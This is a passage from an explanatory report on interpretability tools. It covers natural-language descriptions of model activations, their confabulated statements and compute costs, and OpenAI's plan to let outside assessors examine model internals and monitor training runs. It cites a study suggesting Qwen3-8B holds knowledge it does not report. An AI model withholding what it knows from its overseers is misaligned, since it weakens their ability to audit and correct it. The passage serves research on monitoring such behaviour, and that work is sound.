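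It's also unclear whether more training helps. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat in the Claude models, but Lek, Xia and colleagues found that it grew in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). They reduced the growth by training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single estimate. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones. This improved accuracy in a short final phase of training, but the descriptions became vague over longer training.

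A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can also draw conclusions that the studied model never drew. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. They take this as evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't report, though the verbalizer could have made some of the inferences. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so giving a transcript to a stronger model, when one is available, may be a good alternative to reading activations.

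They also cite tests by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens of description per activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and audits often involve much longer transcripts. SAEs and probes take far less compute per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them, which fits the evidence from their own cases.

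### Outside assessors

So far, model developers have done most of this work themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan for Goodfire, whose researchers will use the company's own platform to "analyze model internals". Their main tasks are to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The quoted plan doesn't specify whether they will use neurons, latents, probes or something else.

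Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
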